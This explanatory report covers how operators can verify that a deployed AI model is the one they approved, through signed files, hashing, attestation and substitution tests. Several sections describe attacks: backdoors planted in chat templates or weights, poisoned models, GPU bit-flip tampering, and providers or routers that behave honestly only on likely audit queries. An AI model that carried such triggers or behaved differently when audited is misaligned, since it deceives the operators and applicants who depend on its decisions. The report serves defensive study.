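# Model integrity verification and explanation dashboards as security controls for deployed AI models

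## What can change in a deployed model, and what a check can show

Model integrity verification means checking that a deployed AI model is the one its operator approved and has not been altered or replaced. The available techniques are signed files, hardware-signed records of what a machine has loaded, statistical tests of a model's answers, and cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer. Some proposals also treat explanation dashboards as a security control. These dashboards show explanations of a deployed model's outputs alongside measures such as error rates. Each technique supports a different claim about the model, and the claims are easy to confuse.

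### The parts of a deployed model

A model's *weights* are the learned numbers, often billions of them, that together with the architecture determine what it computes. Publishers of open-weight models offer these numbers for download. In a language model, the weights only turn a sequence of tokens (numbered fragments of text) into probabilities for the next token. The system needs many other components before a loan officer can type a question and read a reply.

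A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, and a chat template turns the list of messages into one sequence, with control markers that show who is speaking. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that the template is needed because a chat model works by continuing a sequence. Two chat models fine-tuned from the same base model can expect different markers, and using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse. This can happen without a crash, and an earlier post, Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* (2023), warns of "severe, silent performance degradation". A system prompt, which gives the operator's standing instructions on how the model should act, usually comes before the user's first message.

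Serving software loads the weights, runs the arithmetic and picks each token. It depends on drivers and processors, and *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists these dependencies as possible attack routes. The operator may also apply *quantisation*, storing the weights with fewer bits, which makes the model cheaper to run but changes it slightly.

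Users notice changes outside the weights. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026), by the AI company Anthropic, traces complaints about its coding assistant to three changes. One was a line in the system prompt that capped the length of replies. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from this line, but a broader set of evaluations later included one that showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error that sent requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. The error affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, and the company's evaluations did not detect the degradation that users were reporting.

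### A bank and its loan model

Suppose a bank wants a model to screen loan applications. Its staff download an open-weight model, run it on several thousand past applications, look at the errors and approve it. The bank can then run the model on its own machines, where it holds the files, or rent the same model through an API. If it rents, it sends each application to an *endpoint* (the network address of one provider's service for one model) and gets text back, but never sees the files the provider runs. In either case, whatever judges an applicant six months later may differ from the model the bank approved, and the bank can end up with something it did not want in five ways.

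Someone may alter the file before the bank downloads it. *Position* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) lists replacing a model with something malicious among the supply-chain risks of open models, and reports that real attacks have exploited some of those risks. The basic defence is a *hash*, a short fixed-length value computed from a file, which changes if any bit of the file changes. The bank hashes its copy and compares the result with the hash the publisher gives out. This helps little if the attacker can also edit the page that lists the publisher's hash, so publishers can add a *digital signature*. They make the signature with a private key, and anyone with the public key can use it to check who signed the file and that the file is unaltered. According to *Sentry* (2025), the signing tool Sigstore hashes the content and then signs the hash.

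An attacker can alter a model without changing its weights. Fogel (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, changed only the template that ships with a model. The altered packages gave the model hidden instructions when chosen phrases appeared, and they passed every automated security scan on the largest platform for open models. The attacker in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) re-uploads a harmless model with its weights unchanged but its wrapper code and metadata modified. In both cases, a hash of the weights alone would still match the original. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends one signed list of hashes that covers all of a model's files, including the tokenizer and configuration.

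An intruder or an employee can still change a model on the server after it has arrived intact. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up theories of "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement that appears in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk’s xAI tries to explain Grok’s South African race relations freakout*, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 in the morning on 14 May. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company conceded that the change had bypassed its code review for prompts. It mentioned no change to the weights, so a hash of them would presumably still have matched. At the bank, one extra line in the system prompt could make the model favour the clients of a particular broker.

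If the bank rents its model, the provider may serve a different one from the one it advertises, a practice called *model substitution*. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, explain that a provider may answer with a smaller model from the same family or a heavily quantised copy to save memory and computing costs, or divert requests to a less busy variant when load is high. The best evidence that this happens comes from *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of "shadow APIs", which are unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a fingerprint test, which infers which model produced a set of answers. On a medical benchmark, one Google model's accuracy fell from 83.82% through the official API to about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a gap in accuracy does not identify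 its cause and that a fingerprint match is probabilistic. The endpoints also belonged to only three services, chosen partly for popularity, so the figures do not estimate what a registered provider under contract with a bank would do.

Even when an honest provider runs the right model, its answer can be changed on the way back to the customer. Many customers reach providers through a router, an intermediary that offers many models behind one address. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that the router ends the customer's encrypted session and opens another to the provider, so it holds every request and answer in readable form and can rewrite either. For the bank, the plainest case is a router that changes the provider's "decline" to "approve". *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites earlier work that found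 malicious routers in actual use. *VeriRouter* (2026) also counts the choice of an ineligible model and unapproved changes to the request among the risks at this point.

The remaining possibility is that the model was already bad when its publisher released it. A *backdoor* is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, the *trigger*. A backdoored loan model could assess ordinary applications sensibly but approve any that name a certain employer. The bank's trial on past applications would almost certainly miss the backdoor, because none of those applications would contain the trigger. *BadNets* (2017), an early study of backdoored models in the supply chain, recommended that repositories require digital signatures. It also called for ways to detect backdoors, but said this would probably be difficult because the behaviour of a trained network is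 so hard to explain.

### Five statements, and the gaps between them

A check on the bank's model might establish any of the following:

- This file is the published one.
- This machine loaded it.
- This endpoint behaves like it.
- This answer came from it.
- It contains no planted behaviour.

None of these implies the next. Provenance is the record of where a model came from and what was done to it. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), provenance research has yet to answer reliably even the basic question "What model is this?"

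When a bank verifies the publisher's signature on a model's full-precision weights, a match rules out tampering between signing and verification, according to CoSAI. It does not cover what a server loads later. Often, the file that runs is also not the one the publisher signed, because people who run models on their own machines commonly use a version quantised by a third party. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of such files to see whether an outsider could rebuild the files bit for bit from the recorded inputs. None of the repositories made this possible, because none recorded the software build used for quantising. However, in a trial on four repositories, 7 of 8 files came out identical on one common type of processor once Liu and Tsai supplied two details missing from the documentation. A signature from the third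 party would not show that the file was quantised honestly, because someone who quantises dishonestly can also validly sign the result.

An endpoint can misbehave even when the machine has loaded exactly the right file. In August 2025, Anthropic changed how its servers pick the next token, which exposed a hidden fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for the processor. For certain batch sizes and configurations, an operation meant to find the most probable tokens quickly sometimes returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the weights were wrong.

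An endpoint that behaves correctly on the whole may nevertheless give one applicant an answer from somewhere else. Cai and colleagues write the case down as a mixture. If the provider sends a request to the approved model with probability *p* and to a cheaper one otherwise, the answers follow

P_mixed = *p* · P_approved + (1 − *p*) · P_cheaper.

As *p* approaches 1, the mixture becomes harder to distinguish from the approved model by sampling. With *p* at 0.9 and a thousand applications a day, about a hundred applicants a day get their result from a model the bank has not approved. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that such partial substitution cannot be detected from any single response. A check can also miss later changes. Zhang and colleagues warn that an endpoint that passes during one measurement period may not stay consistent afterwards.

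Even perfect evidence that the approved weights produced an answer would not show the bank whether those weights contain a backdoor. The evidence would be just as valid for an answer set off by the backdoor's trigger. Liu and Tsai state that their rebuilding test has the same limit. If the original weights are malicious and the quantisation was not tampered with, the rebuilt file matches and the test does not detect them.

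### When a check counts as a security control

A *security control* is a measure that prevents, detects or limits a defined kind of harm by an adversary. Much useful monitoring falls outside that definition because it is designed to catch accidental faults. For example, Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters after one of its 2025 faults put stray Thai and Chinese characters into English answers. Unlike a misconfigured server, a dishonest provider can adapt to avoid detection. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognises likely audit questions and sends only those to the genuine model. According to Xie and colleagues, a malicious router can limit its rewriting to requests that meet a chosen condition, so that an auditor with a finite set of probes sees nothing wrong.

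To call a check a security control, one must specify who the adversary is, what the adversary can do, how often the check detects an attack, how often it raises a false alarm, and what happens after an alarm. For a signature check at the bank, the adversary can change files on the download site but lacks the publisher's private key. The check is almost certain to detect a change, and false alarms are rare. *BadNets* reports a likely false alarm in which a hosted model matched neither the current nor the earlier version of its published hash, probably because its owner had updated the model and forgotten to update the hash.

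Statistical tests of answers look worse on the same questions. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run once a day against an honest provider, raises about 18 false alarms a year. That might be tolerable if the test caught most substitutions, but when Cai and colleagues ran one such test at the 5% level against quantised copies of smaller models, it detected them less than 20% of the time and usually close to 5%. When the detection rate is that close to the false-alarm rate, an alarm gives almost no information about whether the model was substituted.

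A bank that runs its own model can refuse to load a model file that fails the check, but a bank that rents one has to decide in advance whether one failed test is enough to suspend the endpoint, send applications to human staff and reopen the decisions made since the last clean result. Anyone who offers an explanation dashboard as a security control has to give the same details.

### Whom the bank has to trust

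Every check requires the bank to trust someone. Under CoSAI's approach, a consumer decides whether to trust the identity behind a claim before verifying the signature on it. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) describes a protocol in which a trusted party signs a link between a customer's request and the answer returned, which would expose a router that rewrote the answer. Guan says the signature does not prove which weights ran or that no hidden prompt exists, and if the signer is dishonest, it proves only who signed. Hardware has a similar limit. A processor can issue an *attestation*, a signed statement about the software and data that a machine loaded, but Xie and colleagues point out that this does not prove that the code is benign.

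| Statement | Failure it bears on | Whom or what the bank must trust |
|---|---|---|
| This file is the published one | Someone altered the file before download | The publisher's care of its private key |
| This machine loaded it | Someone altered the weights or settings on the server | The processor's maker, the bank's own verifying software, and an audit of the code that the attestation names |
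| This endpoint behaves like it | The provider serves another model | The reference copy used for comparison, and the provider's inability to recognise test questions |
| This answer came from it | A router altered the answer, or the provider diverted this one request | Whoever signs the answer; with a cryptographic proof, the proof system and the link between the proof and the approved weights |
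| It contains no planted behaviour | The publisher released a backdoored model | The publisher's staff and training data, or the method of searching for triggers |

A bank may trust a publisher to guard its signing key but know nothing about the publisher's training data, which could have introduced a backdoor into the model.

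## Signed model files

If a publisher signs its model files, a bank that downloads them can verify the signature before running anything. Software publishers have long signed their releases, but a model is harder to sign because it is a folder of many files, some tens of gigabytes in size. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains why two older methods suit models badly. If the publisher signs the whole folder as one block, it has to sign everything again after changing a small settings file, and a user who needs only one part has to download and verify the rest. If the publisher signs each file separately, someone can combine correctly signed files from different releases into a model the publisher never published.

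### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) avoids both problems by signing a list of the files. The format comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which published it in June 2025. As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain, one signature can cover datasets as well as the model's own files. The procedure has five steps:

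1. *Hash every file.* The signing program computes a hash for each file, for example with SHA-256, a function that turns a file of any length into 256 bits.
2. *List the hashes in a manifest.* Each entry gives a file's path and its hash. The program writes the list in a fixed form, so that the same folder always produces the same manifest.
3. *Sign the manifest.* The publisher signs this short list with a private key and never has to sign the gigabytes of weights directly.
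4. *Store the signature beside the model.* A separate file holds the manifest, the signature and whatever the verifier needs to check it, such as a certificate. The model's own files stay as they were.
5. *Verify before loading.* The bank's program checks the signature on the manifest, computes the hashes again from the files on its own disk, and compares them with the list.

The manifest is M = {(path₁, h₁), …, (pathₙ, hₙ)}, where hᵢ = H(fileᵢ), and the signature is σ = Sign(private key, M). The bank accepts the model only if σ is valid for M under the publisher's public key and every hash it recomputes matches the one listed in M. Red Hat's worked example uses a small model from IBM's Granite family. The verification command accepts the signed folder but reports a signature mismatch after the configuration file is deleted, even though the weights are unchanged.

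The bank has to verify before loading because a file in Pickle, a common format for models, can run arbitrary code at the moment a program opens it. CoSAI recommends verifying right after the download and, ideally, again just before the model goes from disk into memory, since someone could change the files in between. Its guidance also suggests that hubs, the sites where publishers share models, could reject a folder containing files that the manifest does not list. The bank can apply the same rule to its own servers. (Changes after loading need other checks.)

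### Signing without a long-lived key

Traditionally, a publisher guards one private key for years, and anyone who steals it can sign malicious models in the publisher's name. Sigstore eliminates the long-lived key. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025), a position paper arguing for signing open models, and Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describe how this "keyless" signing works.

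The publisher's computer generates a new key pair. The publisher then logs in to an identity provider, such as GitHub, which issues a token confirming control of the account. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to that account. The certificate is valid only long enough to sign one model. The publisher signs the manifest, and the signature and certificate go into Rekor, a public append-only log. The publisher no longer needs the private key and doesn't keep it, so an attacker who breaks in later can't steal it.

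The bank can still verify the model long after the certificate has expired, because the signature file includes a timestamp from the log and proof that the log contains the entry. Together they show that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid.

The idea of a public log comes from web security. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued certificates to websites. The industry responded with public logs of all certificates, which site owners can search for certificates they never requested. A model publisher can likewise search Rekor for signatures under its own name. An entry it does not recognise would suggest a rogue employee or a hijacked account.

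A log also helps against an attacker who gives one customer a special version of a model and everyone else the normal one, because it makes the second signed version visible. Google, whose security team helped build the OMS software, claims that the log makes such attacks impossible, which seems too strong because somebody still has to look for the second version. Meiklejohn and colleagues are more careful. They say that a web certificate's presence in a log does not mean that it is good, and that protection against maliciously crafted models depends on publishers monitoring their own entries.

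According to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), the log records who signed a file but not which site delivered it. A publisher that uploads one signed file to two sites leaves identical signatures on both. This is mostly harmless for the bank's purpose, because matching hashes show that the file is the right one wherever it came from.

### One changed byte and one changed name

Suppose the bank's model comes from a publisher named Northfield and consists of thirty files. An attacker who controls a download site changes one byte in one of the weight files. This changes about half of the 256 bits in that file's hash, and the probability that the altered file has the old hash by chance is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶. The bank's program finds that one of the thirty hashes does not match and blocks the model from loading.

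The attacker can try to repair this by writing the new hash into the manifest, but Northfield's signature then fails verification because it covers the old manifest. The attacker can also replace Northfield's signature with one made using a different key. The new signature is valid, so the bank notices the change only if its program checks that the signer is Northfield. To verify a keyless signature, the user gives the OMS command the expected identity and identity provider.

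The check does not show how much a changed byte matters. If the manifest covers a text file of release notes, correcting a spelling mistake in that file causes the same failure as altering a weight.

The attacker could instead leave Northfield's files alone, open an account named "Northfeild", and upload a backdoored model signed under that account. Every hash would match, the signature would be valid and the log entry would be genuine. If an employee of the bank had copied the expected identity from the download page, the program would report success. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite a 2024 report of attackers on Hugging Face making their models appear to come from reputable organisations.

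As an administrative control, the bank needs a list of the publishers it trusts and the exact identity each one signs under. It has to get those identities from a source other than the download page, such as a contract.

PoisonGPT, an early demonstration of a poisoned model, shows the difference such a list makes. In 2023, two years before the first stable OMS software, Huynh and Hardouin uploaded a model designed to give misinformation on chosen topics. Signature checking would have alerted a user who expected the model to come from a particular publisher. But a user willing to take a model from any account would have seen a valid signature from an unfamiliar name and probably used the model anyway.

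### Rechecking one part of a large model

Hashing a large model takes time, and many changes affect only a small part of it, as when fine-tuning alters only some of the weights. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* therefore calls for measuring and re-signing models incrementally. A *Merkle tree*, a way of arranging hashes, makes this possible.

Take 64 gigabytes of weights and cut them into 1,024 parts of 64 megabytes each. The program hashes every part. It then joins the hashes in neighbouring pairs and hashes each pair:

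parent = H(left hash, right hash)

Hashing the hashes in pairs reduces 1,024 of them to 512, then 256, and after ten rounds to a single hash, called the root. The root depends on every byte of the model, so a signature on the root covers the whole model.

If the publisher changes one part, the program hashes those 64 megabytes again, recomputes the ten hashes between that part and the root, and reuses everything else. Checking a single part against a signed root takes just as little computation. The verifier needs the part and the ten neighbouring hashes (320 bytes in total) along the path to the root. In general, a model of *n* parts needs about log₂ *n* hashes.

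The publisher avoids this work only because it knows which part it changed. A bank that suspects tampering on its disk has to hash all 64 gigabytes, since an attacker could have changed any part.

For a single model, the tree is a modest improvement on a plain list. OMS's manifest already lets a user check one file without the others. CoSAI recommends hashing portions of very large files separately, and a list of 1,024 such hashes takes 32 kilobytes. The gain is larger for training data. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that a developer commit to its dataset with a structure of this kind and later prove that a given record was or was not in it. For a billion records, a proof that one is included needs about thirty hashes, less than a kilobyte. The bank would still have to trust the developer's claim that it trained the model on that dataset and no other, because, according to the same paper,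 no proof system for training had yet scaled to large models.

### How many models carry a signature

NVIDIA was the first of the large model hubs to sign its models. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the release of version 1.0 of the signing software on 4 April 2025. In July, OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) described an experimental prototype in which Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, automatically signs each model as its author uploads it.

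Nobody appears to have published a count of signed models on public hubs for 2026. The nearest figure comes from studies in 2023 and 2024, cited by Meiklejohn and colleagues, which looked at Hugging Face, where publishers can sign their uploads with a personal key. They found such signatures on fewer than 2% of its models. Those studies predate OMS and measured a different kind of signature, so the present share could be higher. NVIDIA's catalogue is also a poor guide to the share on public hubs, because NVIDIA controls what it publishes there, while anyone can upload to Hugging Face, which hosts more than 2 million models.

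Other software registries give some idea of what affects signing rates. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) compared Hugging Face with Maven and PyPI, which distribute Java and Python packages, and with Docker Hub, which distributes container images. Maven's central registry requires signatures. PyPI made them optional, and Meiklejohn and colleagues report that few authors used them and that a significant portion of the signatures could not be verified. PyPI eventually dropped the feature. NVIDIA and Kaggle have made signing part of the publishing process instead of leaving it to individual authors, which looks like the better approach. It also partly answers an objection that Meiklejohn and colleagues raise against their own proposal, that the tools are too unstable and the cost too high for signing to be worthwhile yet.

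A signature is useful only if someone checks it, and checking lags further behind than signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that publishers have started to sign models, but that checking signatures when a server fetches a model is still manual. The same paper describes a tool from the Sigstore project that verifies a model automatically before the program that serves it starts, and Red Hat includes the tool in one of its products. A bank would have to install something like this itself. NVIDIA's catalogue shows a "Signed" badge beside each signed model, but relying on the badge means trusting the catalogue, which signatures are partly meant to make unnecessary.

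### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature protects a model only against tampering that happens after signing. In its argument for signing, Google assumes that nobody has compromised the system on which the developer trains the model. That assumption can fail. In October 2024, news reports said that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had dismissed an intern for interfering with a training process. CoSAI recommends signing as soon as training ends and again at publication, because an insider could tamper with the model between the two. In the convenient arrangements, signing happens late. NVIDIA signs just before publishing, and the Kaggle prototype signs during the upload.

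Signing at upload also makes the author's hub account as valuable to an attacker as a private key. Meiklejohn and colleagues mention a 2023 search that found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, and some maintainers on that hub can change hundreds of models. As far as these accounts show, Hugging Face has not adopted the Kaggle design, but on any hub that did, a thief with a stolen token could presumably upload a malicious model and receive a valid signature in the victim's name. The public log would record the signature, but the victim would have to be watching the log to notice, and a bank that downloaded the model in the meantime would see nothing wrong.

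It also matters which company signed the model. CoSAI claims that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model, which is true when the developer signs it. In NVIDIA's catalogue, however, users verify models with NVIDIA's certificate, and one of the company's example signed models is Llama 3.1, which Meta developed. A valid signature there establishes that the bank has the copy NVIDIA published. Only a signature or hash from Meta could establish whether that copy matches Meta's.

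CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of signed claim. An integrity claim gives the model's hash, a provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced it, and a property claim states something about the model, such as its score on a benchmark. The signature proves who made the claim and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the claim is true. If the claim turns out to be false, the bank at least knows whom to stop trusting. CoSAI states that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, and a developer can validly sign a model that contains a backdoor.

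Any change to the weights, including one the bank wants, invalidates the original signature. If the bank fine-tunes Northfield's model on its own past loans, Northfield's hashes for the altered files will no longer match. CoSAI says that whoever fine-tunes, quantises or otherwise alters a model becomes a producer and must sign the result. The new signature should refer back to the old one so that a later user can follow the chain of signatures.

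A chain of signatures cannot show whether someone quantised a copy honestly, so Liu and Tsai propose that the quantiser sign a manifest of everything that went into the process, including the original weights, the recipe, the calibration data and the software build. Anyone could then repeat the work and compare hashes. But honest repetitions can differ. When Liu and Tsai quantised the same weights with the same recipe on two common types of processor, three of four formats produced different bytes because the compilers rounded some intermediate results differently. One compiler setting made all four formats match. It raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by 0.06%, which was within the margin of error.

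Without that setting, a verifier has to tolerate small differences, and an attacker can disguise tampering as one of them. Liu and Tsai found that random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could pass as legitimate variation, and that a targeted edit could evade their statistical test. They therefore base their protocol on exact matches. Even an exact match doesn't show that the calibration data was harmless, because the manifest only records which data the quantiser used.

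### Models that arrive without a signature

In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for companies that run open-weight models on their own machines. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that the two companies advise users to "establish provenance before behavior", which means checking the file's signature to confirm that it is the published one before testing what it does. The paper's reason is that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." Fine-tuning or compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections without changing its performance on ordinary tasks, so the bank's trial on past loan applications could go equally well with the original model and with a copy that had lost its safeguards.

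Under the guidance, companies should record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk. Few models on Hugging Face were signed when researchers last counted, so a bank that follows this advice may record that risk often.

The bank can reduce the risk somewhat by signing the model itself. OMS works with a company's private keys, so the bank can sign the exact folder that its staff tested and have its servers refuse anything else. This catches any change between approval and loading, but it cannot reveal whether someone altered the model before the bank downloaded it.

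For that earlier period the bank can at least ask which family of models the weights belong to. Cisco released a free tool for this in April 2026, the Model Provenance Kit, which compares two models and estimates whether they share an origin. It begins with the configuration files, and if two models have identical architecture specifications, it can classify them as related without opening the weights. Many unrelated models are built from the same standard components, however, so when the configuration is ambiguous the kit compares five features of the weights:

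- The geometry of the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token. Their positions relative to one another are particular to a training run and survive fine-tuning.
- The sizes of those embeddings, which reflect how often each word appeared in training.
- The small normalisation layers, which fine-tuning barely changes.
- The way the magnitude of the weights varies from the first layer to the last.
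- The weights themselves, for a sample of matching layers.

For the last of these, the kit computes the cosine between two lists of weights, cos(*a*, *b*) = *a* · *b* / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖). Identical lists give 1, and models trained independently give roughly 0. The kit combines the five features into a score between 0 and 1, and in Cisco's evaluation a threshold of 0.70 separated related models from unrelated ones. The kit leaves out tokenizer similarity because many developers reuse a tokenizer without reusing any weights.

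Cisco tested the kit on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 not. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* reports an accuracy of 96.4%, with a precision of 98.1% (the share of pairs it called related that were) and a recall of 94.6% (the share of related pairs it found). The kit recognised every ordinary fine-tuned or quantised copy. Cisco attributes all four errors to drastic rebuilding, such as shrinking a model from twelve layers to four. That does not quite fit the precision figure, because a precision below 100% means the kit also called at least one unrelated pair related. Cisco ran this fairly small test itself, and its list of difficult cases does not include a publisher deliberately disguising a copy.

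Chang, who works on AI security at Cisco, and her co-authors are cautious about what such a match proves. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied the kit to NVIDIA's Nemotron models, including 22 documented as built on weights from Alibaba's Qwen family. Qwen models made up 20.9% of the 15 most similar models to each of these 22, against 12.0% of the full catalogue of 184 models. That is about three in fifteen, where chance would give about two. For Nemotron models built on Meta's Llama, the Qwen share was zero. The pattern agrees with the documentation across the group, but it would be weak evidence about any single model. Chang and colleagues also note that similarity can come from shared training data or a common "teacher" model, and that their method does not show which of two related models came first.

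Even if the bank knew its model's ancestry for certain, it would not know whether its copy is intact. The kit has to ignore the changes made by fine-tuning in order to recognise a fine-tuned copy, and a malicious edit can be much smaller. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. If the new values were unrelated to the old ones but similar in size, the cosine similarity between the original and altered models would be about 0.9998. The kit would almost certainly report, correctly, that the two models are closely related, but the altered file's hash would not match the original's.

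## Checking the model that is running

A matching hash shows that a file was unaltered when a program read it. The model that evaluates applicants is a copy of that file in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), and it may have been there for weeks. The bank can verify the files on disk after the download, hash the weights again while the server loads them, or keep hashing them in memory while the model answers requests. Only the last check can detect weights that changed after loading.

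### From the disk to the GPU

A server normally hashes a model on the CPU and then copies the weights to the GPU. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs point out that an attacker with access to the GPU's memory or its connection to the CPU could alter the weights after the check but before the model's first answer. They propose computing the hashes on the GPU instead. The GPU hashes many parts of the model at once and combines the results in a Merkle tree. If a model is too large for the GPU's memory, the GPU hashes it in pieces.

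Their other reason for moving the work is speed. They estimate that a CPU can take several minutes to hash a 100-gigabyte model, and claim that a GPU does it in seconds. The GPU could hardly do it faster, because at the 32 gigabytes a second they give for the connection, copying the model takes about three seconds.

Gan and Ghodsi timed *Sentry*, which does the same job on NVIDIA GPUs. Their CPU took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights. The GPU was up to 269 times faster with the hash function SHA-3, but only 1.1 to 30 times faster with SHA-256, which modern CPUs speed up with dedicated instructions. A bank that restarts its servers once a week could tolerate the slower check, but the speedup matters more to a company that starts new servers all day as demand rises.

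Hashing on the GPU closes the gap only if the program then runs the copy it hashed. Spoczynski and Melara's sample loader reads the model file once to hash it and again to load it, so it would miss a change made between the two reads.

### Weights that change in memory

*Sentry* covers tampering that happens before the weights enter GPU memory. Gan and Ghodsi ran most of their tests on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) altered models already in the memory of the same type of card. They exploited Rowhammer, a weakness of memory chips in which heavy use of one row of cells flips bits stored in a neighbouring row.

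Flipping a single bit reduced the accuracy of ResNet50, an image-recognition model, from 80.26% to 0.08%. Across five such models, average accuracy fell from 71.26% to 0.08%. The attack did not change the files on disk, so they would still have passed a signature check.

One bit can do this much damage because of the way a computer stores a weight. In the 16-bit format that Lin and colleagues attacked, a sign bit *s*, an exponent *e* and a fraction *m* together give

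weight = (−1)^*s* · 2^(*e* − 15) · (1 + *m*/1024).

Changing the top bit of *e* from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. Two of the four flips tested hit this bit. The other two hit *m*, where they could change a weight by about 6% at most, and they barely changed average accuracy.

The attack works only if the attacker can run programs on the same GPU as the victim and the card's error correction is off. Lin and colleagues found no flips on two other cards, the A100 and the RTX 3080. Their attack only destroyed accuracy, and a bank would notice fairly quickly that its loan model had become useless. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which flipped bits planted backdoors, which would be much harder to notice.

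TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error correction, which repairs single flipped bits. Lin and colleagues found that this slowed machine-learning tasks by 3–10%. About a year later, *GPUThor* (2026) showed that a stronger attack of the same kind can get past error correction. In August 2026, OSG (2026), which pools computing for researchers, passed on NVIDIA's revised guidance that owners should still turn on error correction but not treat it as a complete defence. NVIDIA also advised them to restrict which parts of the host computer's memory a GPU can reach, review who shares each GPU, and monitor memory errors.

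### Hashing the weights again while the model runs

One flipped bit changes the hash of the weights in memory, so regular rehashing would detect this kind of damage. Spoczynski and Melara's design includes a monitoring command, which repeats the check every 30 seconds in their example. If the bank received a thousand applications a day at an even rate, a corrupted model would on average process fewer than one application before the next check.

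The bank may not be able to check the new hash against the publisher's. Serving software often converts or rearranges weights as it loads them, so the copy in memory no longer matches the file byte for byte. The bank can instead record a reference hash immediately after loading, if it trusts the copy at that moment.

The hashing program runs on the machine it checks, so an intruder with full control of the server could replace it with one that always returns the old hash. The bank therefore needs evidence the intruder cannot alter.

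### Remote attestation, step by step

Remote attestation provides such evidence, because a security chip or a protected part of the processor signs the report and a verifier on another machine checks it. The procedure has six steps:

1. *Measured boot.* As the machine starts, each program hashes the next one before running it and sends the hash to the chip. The chip keeps a running value *r* and updates it each time: *r*_new = H(*r*_old, H(next program)). Software can add to *r* but cannot set it to a value of its choice, so the final *r* depends on every program and on their order.
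2. *The hardware key.* The chip holds a private key that software cannot read out. Its maker certifies the matching public key.
3. *The challenge.* The verifier sends a fresh random number *n*.
4. *The signed report.* The chip signs *r* and *n* together with a public key *pk* that the machine has just generated: σ = Sign(hardware key, (*r*, *n*, *pk*)).
5. *Comparison.* The verifier checks the maker's certificate, the signature and the random number. It then compares *r* with a reference value computed from the approved software.
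6. *Key release.* If everything matches, the verifier sends the key that decrypts the model's weights, locked so that only the holder of the private half of *pk* can open it.

The random number stops an intruder from replaying a report that the machine signed before the break-in. Including *pk* stops an impostor from passing off a healthy machine's report as its own, because the impostor could not decrypt the decryption key it would receive.

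noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* describes a scheme of this kind that Anthropic published with the security firm Pattern Labs in June 2025. A chip measures every stage of the boot, and a key server releases keys only when the measurements match. The document calls itself "just a sketch of our research to start a conversation".

A measured boot may cover the firmware, the operating system and the serving program but not the model's weights. To cover the weights too, the bank can write the hash of its approved model folder into the serving program and have the program load only that model. The program's measurement then also identifies which model it can load.

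### A confidential virtual machine with a GPU

Cloud customers usually rent a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. The cloud company's software controls that server and could ordinarily read or change the virtual machine's memory. A *trusted execution environment* is part of a processor that isolates a computation from the machine's operator and can attest to that computation. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) isolate a whole virtual machine in this way, making it a *confidential* virtual machine.

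The GPU is a separate device with its own memory, so it needs its own attestation. It signs a report on its firmware and settings, and the virtual machine or an outside verifier checks the report. The virtual machine then opens an encrypted connection to the GPU and sends the weights across.

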